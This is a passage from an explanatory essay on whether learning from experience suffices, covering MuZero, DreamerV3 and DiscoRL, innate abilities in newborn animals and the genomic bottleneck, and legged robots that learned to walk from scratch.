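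MuZero's search is much like AlphaZero's, but it uses the learned dynamics function g in place of the game's rules. MuZero ran 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games.

Schrittwieser and colleagues trained the network on stretches of recorded play. Starting from one recorded moment, the network runs through the next five actions that MuZero took, and training compares its three predictions at each step with their targets. The predicted reward should match the reward that MuZero received. The predicted policy should match the probabilities that the search produced at that point. The predicted value should match the final result in a board game. In Atari, it should match the rewards of the next ten steps plus the search's estimate of what would follow. Training adjusts h, g and f together to reduce the errors.

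None of these targets requires the hidden state to resemble the real situation. If somebody paints the walls of the corridor where the robot from the first section looks for its charger, the rewards and the best move stay the same, so MuZero's hidden state doesn't need to include the colour.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, and was slightly stronger at Go with a smaller network. Any accumulated errors in its learned model did no visible harm in long Go searches. MuZero trained with searches of about 0.1 seconds, and when Schrittwieser and colleagues gave it up to ten seconds per move, its play improved as much as AlphaZero's did using the exact rules.

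DeepMind also trained MuZero on 57 Atari games, which AlphaZero could not have played because it was designed for two-player games with a single result at the end. Researchers usually convert Atari scores to a scale on which a random player gets 0% and a human tester 100%. MuZero's median score was 2,041%, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the best earlier program, which learned without a model. MuZero beat R2D2 in 42 of the 57 games. It needed 20 billion frames of each game, which is more than ten years of play at normal speed. Another version learned from less play by searching old games again with the latest network. It reached a median of 731% with about 39 days of play per game.

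MuZero failed completely at some games, which the median does not show. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to cross a room full of hazards and fetch a key before scoring anything. The human tester scored 4,753 points and MuZero scored 0. MuZero also scored 0 in *Pitfall*, where the tester scored 6,464. Random play almost never produces a reward in *Montezuma's Revenge*, whereas a random game of Go always ends with a winner. A search through a learned model cannot find a reward that the model has not learned to predict.

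Saying that MuZero learned board games without the rules is also a slight exaggeration. It trained in an exact simulator that ended each game, scored the result and listed the legal moves in the current position, although MuZero had no such list for the future positions in its search. Schrittwieser and colleagues also drew on their knowledge of chess's drawing rules when they gave the chess network the last 100 positions, instead of the eight AlphaZero used, so that it could predict draws correctly.

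Still, removing the rules from the search matters a great deal for Karpathy's question, because nobody can write down the rules of a kitchen or a company. But a learner can record what it did there and what happened next.

### DreamerV3: one configuration for many tasks

A reinforcement learning program that works well on video games usually fails on robots until an expert adjusts its settings, such as how fast it learns and how much it explores. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) presents DreamerV3, a program designed to avoid this tuning. DreamerV3 used the same settings to learn more than 150 tasks in eight groups, including Atari games, simulated robots and three-dimensional mazes.

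DreamerV3 trains three networks at once: a world model, a value function (the "critic") and a policy (the "actor"). At each step, the world model compresses what the agent sees into a short code. It uses this code, the agent's action and a memory of earlier steps to predict the next code before the next image arrives, along with the reward and whether the episode will continue. The world model is also trained to redraw the image from the code and the memory, which forces the code to preserve what was in the picture. DreamerV3 would therefore record the colour of the corridor walls, which MuZero could ignore.

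Once the world model can predict its own codes, it can run without the environment. Starting from a moment in the agent's past, the actor chooses an action, the model predicts the result, and the two repeat this for about 16 steps. The critic estimates the reward that would come after the imagined sequence ends. Training makes the actor more likely to repeat choices that turned out better than the critic had predicted. When DreamerV3 acts in the real environment, it follows the actor without searching.

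DreamerV3 offers some evidence on Turing's worry that rewards carry too little information. Hafner and colleagues tested it on 14 tasks with parts of the training signal switched off. In one test they stopped rewards and values from shaping the world model's codes, and in another they stopped images from doing so. Performance fell far more without the training signal from images. This supports Sutton's reply that a learner gets most of its information from what it senses.

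The single configuration works largely because DreamerV3 brings signals of very different sizes onto a common scale. A perfect score in the Atari game *Pong* is 21, while good scores in *Seaquest* approach a million. With an ordinary squared error, settings that suit one of these games can make learning in the other unstable or very slow. DreamerV3 compresses large numbers with the function

symlog(x) = sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1)

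which turns 21 into about 3.1 and a million into about 13.8. Small numbers hardly change.

A similar problem arises with exploration. DreamerV3 gives the actor a small bonus for varying its choices, and the right size for this bonus depends on how large the rewards are. So it divides predicted returns by their range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, but only when this shrinks them. It never enlarges small returns. In a maze where the agent has not yet found a reward, predicted returns may differ by 0.01 through noise alone, and scaling up that difference would make the actor settle on one route for no good reason.

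Hafner and colleagues removed these and other techniques one at a time. Each was critical for some tasks and made little difference to others. DreamerV3 is one algorithm, but it combines separate fixes for different problems, so it is less simple than the phrase "one configuration" suggests.

DreamerV3 beat PPO, the standard general-purpose method, in every group of tasks, and it matched or beat nearly all the specialised programs. On Atari, with 200 million frames per game, it outperformed MuZero using a fraction of the computing. EfficientZero held the record on an Atari test that allows only two hours of play, but it restarted levels in a way that makes the comparison difficult.

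People still tuned the algorithm, but they did most of it beforehand. The first Dreamer could only control continuous movements, and the second did well on Atari. For the third, Hafner and colleagues tried several established ways to scale returns but could not find settings for them that worked everywhere. They also adjusted one setting for each benchmark, the amount the networks train per step of new experience. An engineer with a new task still benefits, because they don't have to repeat the earlier work. The best test of that benefit came in a game where it was impractical for the researchers to experiment with settings.

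### Diamonds in Minecraft

*Minecraft* puts the player in a randomly generated world made of blocks. To obtain a diamond, the player must collect wood, make a series of tools, dig for iron, smelt it and dig much deeper. This takes experienced players about 20 minutes. Earlier programs had needed recordings of human play, or training tasks that became harder as the program improved, to obtain diamonds.

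Hafner and colleagues ran DreamerV3 with its default settings ten times, and all ten runs found diamonds within 100 million steps. Finding a diamond at some point in training is much easier than finding one in most games. Each run took nine days on one graphics processor. VPT, a program that first learned from recordings of paid players, had used 720 processors for nine days.

The researchers built some help into the agent's rewards and observations. In each episode, the agent received one point the first time it obtained each of twelve items, starting with wooden ones such as a plank and a crafting table, continuing through a stone pickaxe, a furnace and an iron pickaxe, and ending with the diamond. People who know the game worked out this list as a route to the diamond. The agent still had to discover how to get each item and how many it needed, but the reward contained part of the solution,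 much like a tenth of a point for each roll towards the charger. The agent also gained or lost a hundredth of a point for each heart of health. It could see the largest number of each item it had held so far, which showed how far along the route it was.

Hafner and colleagues also changed the game. A player normally breaks a block by holding down the mouse button for several seconds. The agent chose one of 25 actions 20 times per second, so an untrained agent choosing at random would have to pick the same action hundreds of times in a row. For 400 steps, the probability is (1/25)⁴⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁵⁶⁰. Following earlier work, the researchers made blocks break within a few steps. They also made crafting a tool a single action, combined jumping with moving forward, and fixed bugs that human testers had found.

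They argue that holding down a button isn't an interesting part of the challenge in *Minecraft*. That is reasonable, and the changes did not make the task easy. PPO and two other established programs had the same rewards and altered game, and none found a diamond. But the calculation shows how badly random exploration does when useful behaviour takes many small steps. People avoid the problem because they already know that a button can be held down.

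Hafner and two colleagues described his next system, Dreamer 4, in September 2025. It also obtained diamonds in *Minecraft*, but it learned its world model from recordings of people playing and practised entirely inside that model, rather than learning by interacting with the game.

### DiscoRL: a learning rule that a computer found

MuZero and DreamerV3 learn their values and policies using rules that people wrote, just as Sutton wrote the temporal-difference rule. In *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar et al., 2025), a computer searched for such a rule instead. This kind of research is called meta-learning, or learning to learn.

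DiscoRL has two nested loops. In the inner loop, an agent plays a game, and a second network acts as its learning rule. This network takes the agent's actions, rewards and predictions as input and outputs targets, which are the action probabilities and predictions the agent should have produced. The agent adjusts itself towards these targets and keeps playing.

The outer loop improves the learning rule by training a population of agents in many games and changing the rule's numbers in whatever direction would have led the agents to collect more reward. Suppose two versions of the rule each train a corridor robot. After the first success, one version raises the probability of rolling right from 50% to 51%, and the other raises it to 70%. If the second robot collects more reward in its later trips, the outer loop adjusts the rule to make larger changes. With only one corridor, the outer loop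 might produce a rule that always raises the probability of rolling right, so it needs many different games to find a rule that helps in general.

Oh and colleagues did not specify what some of the agent's predictions should mean when the search began. They found that the discovered predictions carried useful information about upcoming events, such as large rewards and moments when the policy would give several actions similar probabilities.

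The first large search used the 57 Atari games and produced a rule called Disco57. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) gives its Atari score as 13.86, higher than that of any rule designed by hand. This is the average of the middle half of the scores, on a scale where the human tester gets 1. The agents in this test started untrained, but the rule had been developed on the same 57 games, so a high score is only weak evidence of generality.

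Results on other games are more informative. Disco57 also worked well in ProcGen (16 games with randomised levels), *Crafter* (a simplified relative of *Minecraft*) and *NetHack* (a complicated dungeon game). A later rule, Disco103, performed even better. The search that produced it also used the ProcGen games and 30 tasks in three-dimensional mazes, so ProcGen is not an unseen test for Disco103.

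An earlier experiment makes it less likely that such rules merely store knowledge of particular games. The rule in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) came from a few toy environments, including simple grids, but agents using it learned to play a number of Atari games.

### Is a learned rule clean?

Disco57 is simple to use, since the same fixed network trains every agent in every game, but it is hard to interpret. Sutton's rule fits on one line and a reader can see why it works, whereas the discovered rule is stored in a network's weights, and Oh and colleagues had to run experiments to find out what its predictions meant.

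Researchers can sometimes turn a learned rule into a readable one. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022) describes a search for the part of a learning rule that discourages an agent from changing its policy too much at once. The researchers studied the network the search produced and wrote an explicit formula based on what they saw. They could also guarantee that the method would converge on the best policy under ideal conditions, because they had restricted the search to a family of rules with that property. But mathematicians had already worked out that family, so this result depended on more human theory than DiscoRL did.

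In 2019 the computer scientist Jeff Clune proposed a larger version of this programme, "AI-generating algorithms", which would produce general intelligence by automating the search for network designs, learning rules and training environments. He thought this might succeed sooner than the usual approach, in which researchers invent the pieces of an intelligent system and then try to fit them together. DiscoRL automates the search for learning rules, but people still designed its networks and chose its environments.

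The choice of environments matters because the games are effectively the outer loop's training data. Designers made the Atari games for people, with frequent points, visible goals and difficulties a beginner can overcome. A rule that does well in them may depend on those features. The improvement from Disco57 to Disco103 suggests that the choice of environments affects the result, although the search for Disco103 also used more computing.

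Several projects have tried to reduce this dependence. *Learning to Optimize for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) mentions a method by Jackson and colleagues that automatically picks difficult environments while it searches for a learning rule, which made the resulting rules generalise better. In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) applied a related idea to training a single agent. His system, MAESTRO, looks for combinations of level and opponent in which the agent scores far below what it could have. As the agent improved, the levels MAESTRO selected had more walls in a laser tag game and sharper turns in a racing game. MAESTRO can thus provide the rising difficulty that AlphaZero got from playing itself, but a programmer still has to write the laser tag game and define what a level may contain.

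*GREMLIN* (2026) uses DiscoRL's method without human-designed games. Its environments are neural networks with random settings, which determine what happens after each action. The experiment was small, with sixteen environments and simple agents, and it is unclear whether longer training would produce a competitive rule. The environments were also selected, since most random worlds presumably contain little worth learning. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (2026) instead uses a program to generate the discovery tasks.

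People also chose what DiscoRL's outer loop should maximise and how it should search. They chose to maximise reward, as the games define it. A different objective, such as learning quickly from little experience, might have led to a different rule. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that researchers had hardly compared the alternative search methods. DiscoRL therefore still contains a hand-written learning procedure, the one that searches for the rule. Another outer loop could search for that procedure too, but somebody would have to write the new loop.

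### One agent for each task

Toby Ord observed that MuZero was a general method for making specialists, and the same is true of DreamerV3 and DiscoRL. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a new MuZero network for each board game and each of the 57 Atari games. Hafner and colleagues trained a new DreamerV3 agent for each task and name a single world model for all tasks as a goal for future research. DiscoRL's agents also start again in every game. Only the learning rule carries over, so earlier experience can improve how a new agent learns but doesn't give it any knowledge of the world.

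Ord wondered whether this was more than a design choice, because reward might carry so little information that a reinforcement learner can master only one thing at a time. DreamerV3 gives some reason to doubt this explanation, because it learns mainly from images, which are rich in information. But nobody has shown that one DreamerV3 agent could learn all 150 tasks, so the doubt is untested.

Sutton replied that MuZero's makers had not wanted one agent for all games, and that researchers should ask about transfer between situations, not between tasks. These systems have achieved some transfer of that kind. Every *Minecraft* episode takes place in a new world, and DreamerV3 could not have found diamonds without using what it had learned in other worlds. Yet these worlds all have the same kinds of blocks, the same recipes and the same 25 actions, so they differ from each other much less than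 chess differs from cooking, and a person can move between those two.

Sutton told Patel that training a network on something new often damages what it learned before. MuZero and DreamerV3 limit the damage by storing past experience and mixing it into their training. MuZero, for example, kept its most recent million board games. This works well when all the experience comes from one game. A single agent that learned chess, cooking and driving would have to keep retraining on stored experience of all three, or learn in a way that did less damage.

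Hafner and colleagues mention Gato, a DeepMind system in which one network learned many different tasks by imitating expert demonstrations. It could not improve on its own. The systems that did learn from their own experience were specialists. Sutton's reply is a fair defence of MuZero's makers, but it does not supply the missing example of an agent that learns many unrelated things from experience in one lifetime.

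### Has anyone learned a model and planned with it?

In 2026 Sutton said in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that AlphaGo could plan because people already knew how the moves work. Where a system has to learn its model first, he said, there were "no instances of learning the model and then planning with the model", though he added that there was probably some counterexample.

MuZero is a clear counterexample. It learned a model of Go from recorded games, searched that model before every move, and played at least as well as a program that had the exact rules. DreamerV3 probably counts too, although it doesn't search when it acts. Sutton and Barto's textbook treats any use of a model to improve a policy as planning, which includes training the actor on imagined sequences. Hafner and colleagues cite Sutton's 1991 system Dyna as a source of the idea.

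Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student and the co-founder of their company, immediately narrowed the claim, saying that nobody had done it "with self-discovered abstractions". Other people's models predict what happens in the next second or millisecond, while people plan in larger units. Sutton had illustrated this to Patel with Patel's own trip from California to Edmonton. A traveller can think "if I take this flight, I will be in Edmonton" without predicting each step through the airport.

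Javed's version is much better supported. MuZero discovers one kind of abstraction, since its hidden state can leave out whatever is irrelevant to reward. But it doesn't discover how long each step in its plans should be. In Atari, each step covers four frames, or a fifteenth of a second. DreamerV3's imagined sequences in *Minecraft* last 16 steps, which is less than a second of play, while a skilled player needs about 24,000 steps to get a diamond. Beyond those 16 steps, DreamerV3 relies on its critic, which predicts how much reward will follow but doesn't plan how to get it.

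In Go, people had already supplied a suitable planning step, a whole move, so MuZero didn't have to plan the hand movements for picking up a stone. This may partly explain why search helped so much more in Go than in Atari. Across the Atari games, longer searches improved MuZero's scores only slightly, with gains ending at around 100 simulations. It also played well when it followed its policy with no real search. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the Atari models were less accurate, and both explanations could be true.

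Javed also objected to simulators that engineers build and repair by hand. He prefers agents to build the simulators they learn from, so that they can correct wrong predictions through further experience. DreamerV3 already does this during training, but the experience that corrects its world model comes from another simulator that people built, and it stops learning when training ends.

### What people supplied

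| Input | MuZero | DreamerV3 | DiscoRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Exact simulators of three board games and 57 Atari games, with a list of legal moves for the current position in board games | Simulators for more than 150 tasks, including an altered version of *Minecraft* | 57 games for the first rule and 103 for the later one |
| Reward | Win, draw or loss in board games; the score in Atari | Each task's own score; twelve milestones and small health rewards in *Minecraft* | The games' scores, which guided both the agents and the search for the rule |
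| Built-in structure and knowledge | Tree search, the three functions, convolution, and an encoding of moves for each board game | The design of the world model, convolution for images, and the techniques for handling signals of different sizes | The networks for the agents and the rule, and the method of the outer loop |
| Prepared data | None | None | No demonstrations, but the choice of games played a similar role |
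| Tuning or intervention | Different search settings for board games and Atari, and a fixed schedule that made Atari play less random over time | Development over three generations, and an amount of training per step chosen for each benchmark | Automatic search for the update rule, with the games and objective chosen by researchers |

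## Newborn animals: what is present before experience

MuZero, DreamerV3 and DiscoRL all learned in worlds that people had built. Animals learn in the real world, where nobody writes their rewards or prepares their data, so they look like better evidence that a learner needs only experience. Karpathy doubts that animals show this, because he thinks they have most of what they need before they start learning.

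Karpathy's argument begins with a zebra foal, which runs across the savannah after its mother within a few dozen minutes of birth. This requires coordinating its eyes, its balance and many muscles. A reinforcement learner with no prior would start by moving at random, which would not get a foal running that soon. So the foal must owe the skill to the growth of its brain before birth, and to a starting state that evolution has encoded in its DNA. He thinks that much of what people call learning in animals is really maturation, and that most of the rest resembles finetuning, in which engineers adjust a network that can already do a great deal.

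The zebra foal suits his argument better than many animals would because zebras are precocial, meaning their young can move about soon after birth. Newborn squirrels, Sutton's example, are blind and helpless. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador writes in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019) that squirrels can jump from tree to tree within months of birth. Those months leave plenty of time for learning, but the squirrel's brain and body are also still growing.

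### Growth and practice

Learning is a lasting change in behaviour that results from experience. Maturation is change through growth, which happens whether or not the animal practises. An ability is innate if it doesn't depend on experience of the things it deals with. Birth doesn't cleanly separate learning from maturation, since adult teeth grow years later without any practice, and newborn babies prefer their mother's voice because they heard it in the womb.

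An experimenter can separate maturation from learning by stopping the animal from practising. In 1926, the psychologist Leonard Carmichael kept salamander and frog embryos in an anaesthetic that let them grow but not move. Once untreated embryos of the same age were swimming freely, he put the drugged ones in fresh water. Within about half an hour, many of them swam as well as the untreated ones, so swimming depended on growth and required little or no practice.

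Walking in mammals also seems to follow a schedule of growth. Martin Garwicz and colleagues compared 24 species in 2009 and found that adult brain size largely predicts the time from conception to the first steps. A zebra spends about a year in the womb, while a human baby is born after nine months with a brain that has much longer to grow. Human babies therefore walk less late when age is counted from conception rather than birth. This supports Karpathy's suspicion that people mistake maturation for learning, although practice may still be necessary once the brain is ready.

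Some inherited behaviour is very specific. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ in length and complexity. Zador describes experiments in which young mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dug burrows like those of their biological parents. Rats avoid the smell of fox urine even if they have never met a fox. In Marcus's formula, these are cases of innate knowledge, k.

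An animal can also inherit a mechanism for learning something without inheriting the knowledge itself. Rats have place cells, neurons that become active when the animal is in a particular spot. These cells form a map the first time a young rat explores outside the nest, so the tendency to form maps is innate. The rat learns the contents of the map, which change whenever it enters a new environment.

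The distinction between inherited learning mechanisms and inherited knowledge matters because a learning algorithm might reproduce only the first. If animals inherited only good mechanisms, somebody might write one down as a program and leave it running. But if they also inherit a lot of knowledge about predators, burrows and gaits, a program that copied only the mechanism would not repeat their success.

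Zador argues on evolutionary grounds that most animal behaviour comes from the genome. If two species end up equally capable, but one performs at 98% of its adult level at birth while the other starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up, the first will outcompete the second because more of its young survive and it can reproduce sooner. Learning is useful when the world changes too fast for inherited behaviour to keep up. An animal that eats fruit can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are. This explains why evolution would favour innate skills, but finding out which skills are innate requires experiments that control what animals experience.

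### Chicks that saw one object

Chicks can see and walk soon after hatching, and an experimenter can control everything they see from the start. Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University hatched chicks in darkness and raised each one alone in a chamber with screens on two walls. For the first week, the only object in sight was a virtual shape that rotated through 60 degrees. Chicks imprint on a conspicuous object they see early in life, normally the mother hen, and try to stay near it. In the second week, one screen showed the familiar shape from a new angle and the other showed a different shape. The chicks spent more time with the familiar shape at all 11 new angles. This task is difficult because rotating one of these shapes can change the image more than replacing it with the other shape does.

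One could conclude that chicks are born knowing how solid objects look from different sides. In *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) tested whether a network without this knowledge could learn it from the same views. They built a copy of the chamber in a video game engine and moved a virtual chick around in it. For each of the four rearing conditions, they recorded 80,000 small images through the chick's eyes, or a little over two hours at ten images per second. They then used these images to train vision transformers, which have less built-in spatial structure than convolutional networks.

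The training used no labels. Its main version relied on a single idea, that things seen within 300 milliseconds of each other probably belong together. If z_t is the network's internal description of one image, training reduces

loss = −log [ (exp(sim(z_t, z_t+1)/τ) + exp(sim(z_t, z_t+2)/τ)) / Σ exp(sim(z_t, z_k)/τ) ]

where sim measures how alike two descriptions are, τ is 0.5, and the sum covers all the other images in the batch. Suppose that a batch has the next two images and ten unrelated ones. If the network gives the next two a similarity of 0.9 and the others 0.1, the loss is about 0.70. If it describes every image alike, with similarities of 0.9 throughout, the loss is about 1.79. The network therefore has to ignore what changes from moment to moment, such as the angle of a turning object, while still telling different scenes apart.

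All of these networks matched or outperformed the chicks, though the smallest did worse than the others. Untrained networks did worst, and performance rose with the number of images, so the ability came from learning. Pandey and colleagues add that 80,000 images is not many for an animal. If a chick sleeps half the time and its brain learns from a new image every 100 milliseconds while awake, the chick gets about 430,000 images on its first day.

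However, the networks had help with the test. After training the networks, Pandey and colleagues added a simple classifier and trained it on labelled images of both shapes, usually from 11 of the 12 viewpoints. The chicks had no labels and had seen only one shape in their first week. But with labels from a single viewpoint, the networks did about as well as the chicks, and a version with no labels scored above chance. The networks also learned passively from recorded images, whereas a chick decides where to look.

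I take this as good evidence that an animal can learn to recognise objects without innate knowledge of objects. But to pass the test, the chick also has to care about the object and walk towards it, and imprinting supplies both. Chicks also seem to have some innate knowledge of what to imprint on. Giorgio Vallortigara and colleagues reported in 2005 that chicks with no visual experience preferred dots that moved like a walking animal to dots that moved in other ways. A crude preference is enough to get the chick to look at its mother, and the chick can then use a general learning mechanism to learn what she looks like.

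### Faces and hidden objects

Human babies may learn about faces in a similar way. Babies can tell faces apart soon after birth, and Zador cites monkeys that preferred faces the first time they saw any. *Complex computation from developmental priors* lists the recognition of face-like objects in the womb as an example of inborn behaviour. In the best-known experiment, researchers shone three dots of light through the mother's abdomen, and fetuses turned more often towards dots arranged like two eyes and a mouth than towards the same pattern upside down. A preference for two dots above one is much less than knowledge of faces, but it could lead a newborn to look at them.

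Experience then shapes face recognition considerably. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) describes how six-month-old babies can tell apart individual faces of both monkeys and people, but lose much of this skill with monkeys by nine months. The evidence from monkeys is also less settled than Zador suggests. In 2017, Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues raised monkeys that never saw a face. The monkeys did not develop the usual face-selective areas of the brain, and they looked more at hands than at faces. If monkeys have an innate template for faces, a few months without seeing any can override it.

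Research on what babies know about objects relies on their tendency to look longer at events that surprise them. In a classic experiment from the 1980s, Renée Baillargeon and colleagues placed a box behind a hinged screen. The screen swung up, hid the box and then kept rotating, as if the box were no longer there. Babies of about five months looked longer at this than at a screen that stopped when it reached the box. Many psychologists concluded that babies know that hidden objects continue to exist. But babies of that age have lived for over 3,500 hours and could have learned a great deal in that time, even though they slept for much of it.

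In a related test, a block hides the middle of a moving rod. Four-month-old babies treat the two visible ends as parts of one object, while newborns treat them as two separate pieces. This aspect of object perception, at least, changes after birth, and the cause could be either learning or maturation.

### Practice before birth

Experiments like Wood's count experience from when the animal first sees light, but the visual system is active before then. In 1991, Markus Meister, Carla Shatz and colleagues recorded from the retinas of newborn ferrets and fetal cats, which could not yet see. They found bursts of activity, called retinal waves, that spread across the retina from one cell to the next.

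The waves matter because a growing brain strengthens connections from cells that fire together. During a wave, neighbouring cells in the retina fire at almost the same time and distant ones do not. The brain can use this timing to arrange its connections into an orderly map of the retina. Waves start independently in each eye, which helps the brain keep the two eyes' connections separate. In mice, the waves shortly before the eyes open tend to travel in the direction the scene will move when the animal walks forward. In 2021, Xinxin Ge, Michael Crair and colleagues reported that disrupting these waves made the mice's visual systems worse at detecting the direction of motion.

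Before birth, patterns of activity adjust the animal's neural connections. This is usually defined as development, because the animal hasn't experienced anything outside itself, but the mechanism resembles learning. An engineer might call it pretraining on synthetic data. One rule for adjusting connections may work both before and after birth, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a clean algorithm. But evolution shaped the patterns the rule is applied to, so the animal is still not a blank slate when it first sees.

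Fetuses also move their limbs long before they need them. Based on studies of sleeping newborn rats, the neuroscientist Mark Blumberg has argued that twitches help the nervous system learn which muscle moves which part of the body. The foal may therefore have done some of its random twitching in the womb. That possibility weakens the contrast Karpathy draws between a foal and a learner that starts with random movements.

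### A genome is too small to list the brain's connections

Whatever an animal inherits has to come through its genome, apart from what the egg and the mother's body contribute. This puts a limit on how detailed the inheritance can be. The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ nucleotides, and each is one of four letters, so it carries two bits:

3 × 10⁹ × 2 = 6 × 10⁹ bits = 750 megabytes

Zador rounds this up to a gigabyte, about an hour of streaming video. He then estimates what a full list of the brain's connections would take. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 synapses each, which gives 10¹⁴ synapses, or 100 trillion. Naming the neuron at the other end of a synapse means picking one out of 10¹¹, which takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. The list would need

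10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

or roughly 460 terabytes, without recording how strong any connection is. That is about 600,000 times the capacity of the genome. Put differently, the genome has one bit for every 17,000 synapses, even if it does nothing except wire the brain.

Small animals do not face this problem. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a table of which ones connect to which takes about 90,000 bits, while its genome holds about 200 million bits. The wiring is nearly the same in every worm of an inbred strain.

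A mammal's genome has to contain rules for wiring neurons instead of a list of connections. Such rules can be very short. For example, "Connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" describes a grid of any size. Zador calls the genome's limited capacity the genomic bottleneck, and suggests that it is useful because a genome with no room for details can only pass on patterns that work in many situations. He points out that evolution could have made the genome bigger, since one species of lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours.

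A short rule can settle an enormous number of connections without any experience, so the genome's inability to specify 100 trillion connections individually doesn't show that experience must specify the rest. The arithmetic does bear on Karpathy's comparison of the brain's starting state to the initial settings of a network with billions of parameters. That comparison could be read to mean that the foal inherited a file of finished weights, like the one a language model has after pretraining, but the genome is too small to hold one. The foal inherited something more like a program that grows a network.

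### Can a tiny genome produce a skilled network?

A simple rule can describe a grid of neural connections, but such a grid would not enable a newborn animal to run. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, including Zador, 2024) tested whether a small set of rules could specify a network that performs a task before any training.

The method uses two networks. The larger one, the "p-network", does the task and represents the brain. The smaller one, the "g-network", represents the genome. Every neuron in the p-network has a label made of ones and zeros, like a pattern of molecules on its surface. The g-network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running the g-network on every pair produces the whole p-network.

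The aim is to find a genome G that makes

J = E₀(G) + γH(G)

as small as possible. E₀ is the error of the new network before it has learned anything, H is the size of the genome, and γ sets how much size matters. In practice, Shuvaev and colleagues fixed the size and reduced the error. They trained the p-network briefly on its task, taught the g-network to approximate the resulting connections, grew a fresh p-network from it, and repeated the cycle. For the simplest task, they did this 500 times.

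| Task | Compression | Result before training |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% correct (fully trained: 98%; chance: 10%) |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% correct |
| Photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% correct (fully trained: 89%; chance: 10%) |
| The video game *BeamRider* | about 3,500-fold | close to the trained score |
| A simulated running cheetah | 4.9-fold | close to the trained score |

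The simulated cheetah is the closest parallel here to the foal. With random initial connections, it flailed on the spot, and after thousands of attempts it often learned to tumble or slide on its back instead of running. Cheetahs with connections generated from the compressed genome ran normally on their first attempt. When Shuvaev and colleagues increased gravity by half, these cheetahs did badly at first but adapted faster than cheetahs with a full copy of the trained connections. The copies had to unlearn unusual ways of moving that did not work in heavier gravity.

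So a genome much smaller than a network can give it real skills at birth. But the compressed photograph network only started further along the same learning curve as an untrained one, and did not learn any faster. The skill also didn't always carry over to other tasks. A genome for digits slightly slowed learning on clothing pictures, while a genome for photographs helped with house numbers.

The experiment explains less about how a genome could come to contain such skills. Shuvaev and colleagues copied what each generation had learned back into the genome, and they acknowledge that animals can't do this. Real evolution relies on chance variation and survival. The compression also fell far short of the 600,000-fold in Zador's estimate, and for running, the task that matters for the zebra, it was under fivefold in the table. Greater compression made the cheetah's first attempts only modestly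 worse, but nobody has shown that these rules would scale up to an animal that runs on real ground and sees where it is going.

### Robots that learned to walk from scratch

Karpathy assumes that a learner starting with random movements couldn't be running around within an hour. In 2022, two groups at Berkeley tested something close to this on the A1, a four-legged robot with 12 motors.

In *A Walk in the Park* (Smith, Kostrikov and Levine, 2022), the robot chose random actions for the first minute. It then acted 20 times a second and learned from every action, while a laptop corrected its value function 20 times between one action and the next. At first it shuffled backwards. After five minutes it was inching forward, after ten it took large steps but lost its balance, and after about 20 it could walk. All four runs on a flat floor succeeded. The robot also learned to walk on a memory-foam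 mattress, deep bark mulch, a lawn and a hiking trail, starting from scratch each time.

Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022), in *DayDreamer*, gave the same type of robot a harder start, on its back. They used an earlier version of DreamerV3, so the robot practised in its own world model while it moved. It rolled over within five minutes, stood up about 20 minutes later and walked after about an hour. When the researchers pushed it with a pole, it took ten more minutes to learn to withstand light pushes and to get up quickly after hard ones. An established method without a world model learned only to roll over.

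Neither robot learned in a simulator first or copied a demonstration, but the engineers helped in other ways. Smith and colleagues let each joint move only a limited distance from a crouching pose. When they removed this limit in a simulation, the robot made no progress. That simulation is the closest match to Karpathy's foal with its random spasms, and its result supports his view. They also used simulation to choose how strongly the motor control damped the robot's movements, and they changed the crouch after the real robot fell too often in early trials. Their first reward, for speed in the direction the robot was facing, taught it to dive onto its head, so they rewarded speed along the ground instead. After a fall, a ready-made program stood the robot up again.

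Wu and colleagues left the robot to get up by itself, but they wrote more of the solution into the reward. The reward had five parts: being upright, then matching the hip, shoulder and knee angles of a standing robot, and finally forward speed. Each part counted only once the robot had largely achieved the ones before it, which set the order of learning. People also moved the robot when it reached the edge of the training area, and a filter smoothed its commands to protect the motors.

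More recent projects have shortened training times and moved on to robots that are harder to control. *Gait in Eight* (2025) extends this kind of learning to walking in every direction, and cites work from 2024 in which a robot learned to walk from three minutes of real-world data, with part of the physics built into its model. According to *Robot Trains Robot* (2025), humanoids still rarely learn from scratch in the real world. In its setup, a robotic arm trains the humanoid by catching it, giving it rewards, choosing what it practises and resetting it after a failure. With this help, one humanoid improved a walk it had already learned and learned a swinging movement from scratch.

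Most humanoids still learn to walk in simulation. *MuJoCo Playground* (2025) reports training one humanoid in under 15 minutes and two others in under 30. All three then walked on real floors. These times are not comparable with the foal's, because a simulator can run thousands of robots at once. Smith and colleagues mention a quadruped that got 80 hours of simulated practice in 20 minutes.

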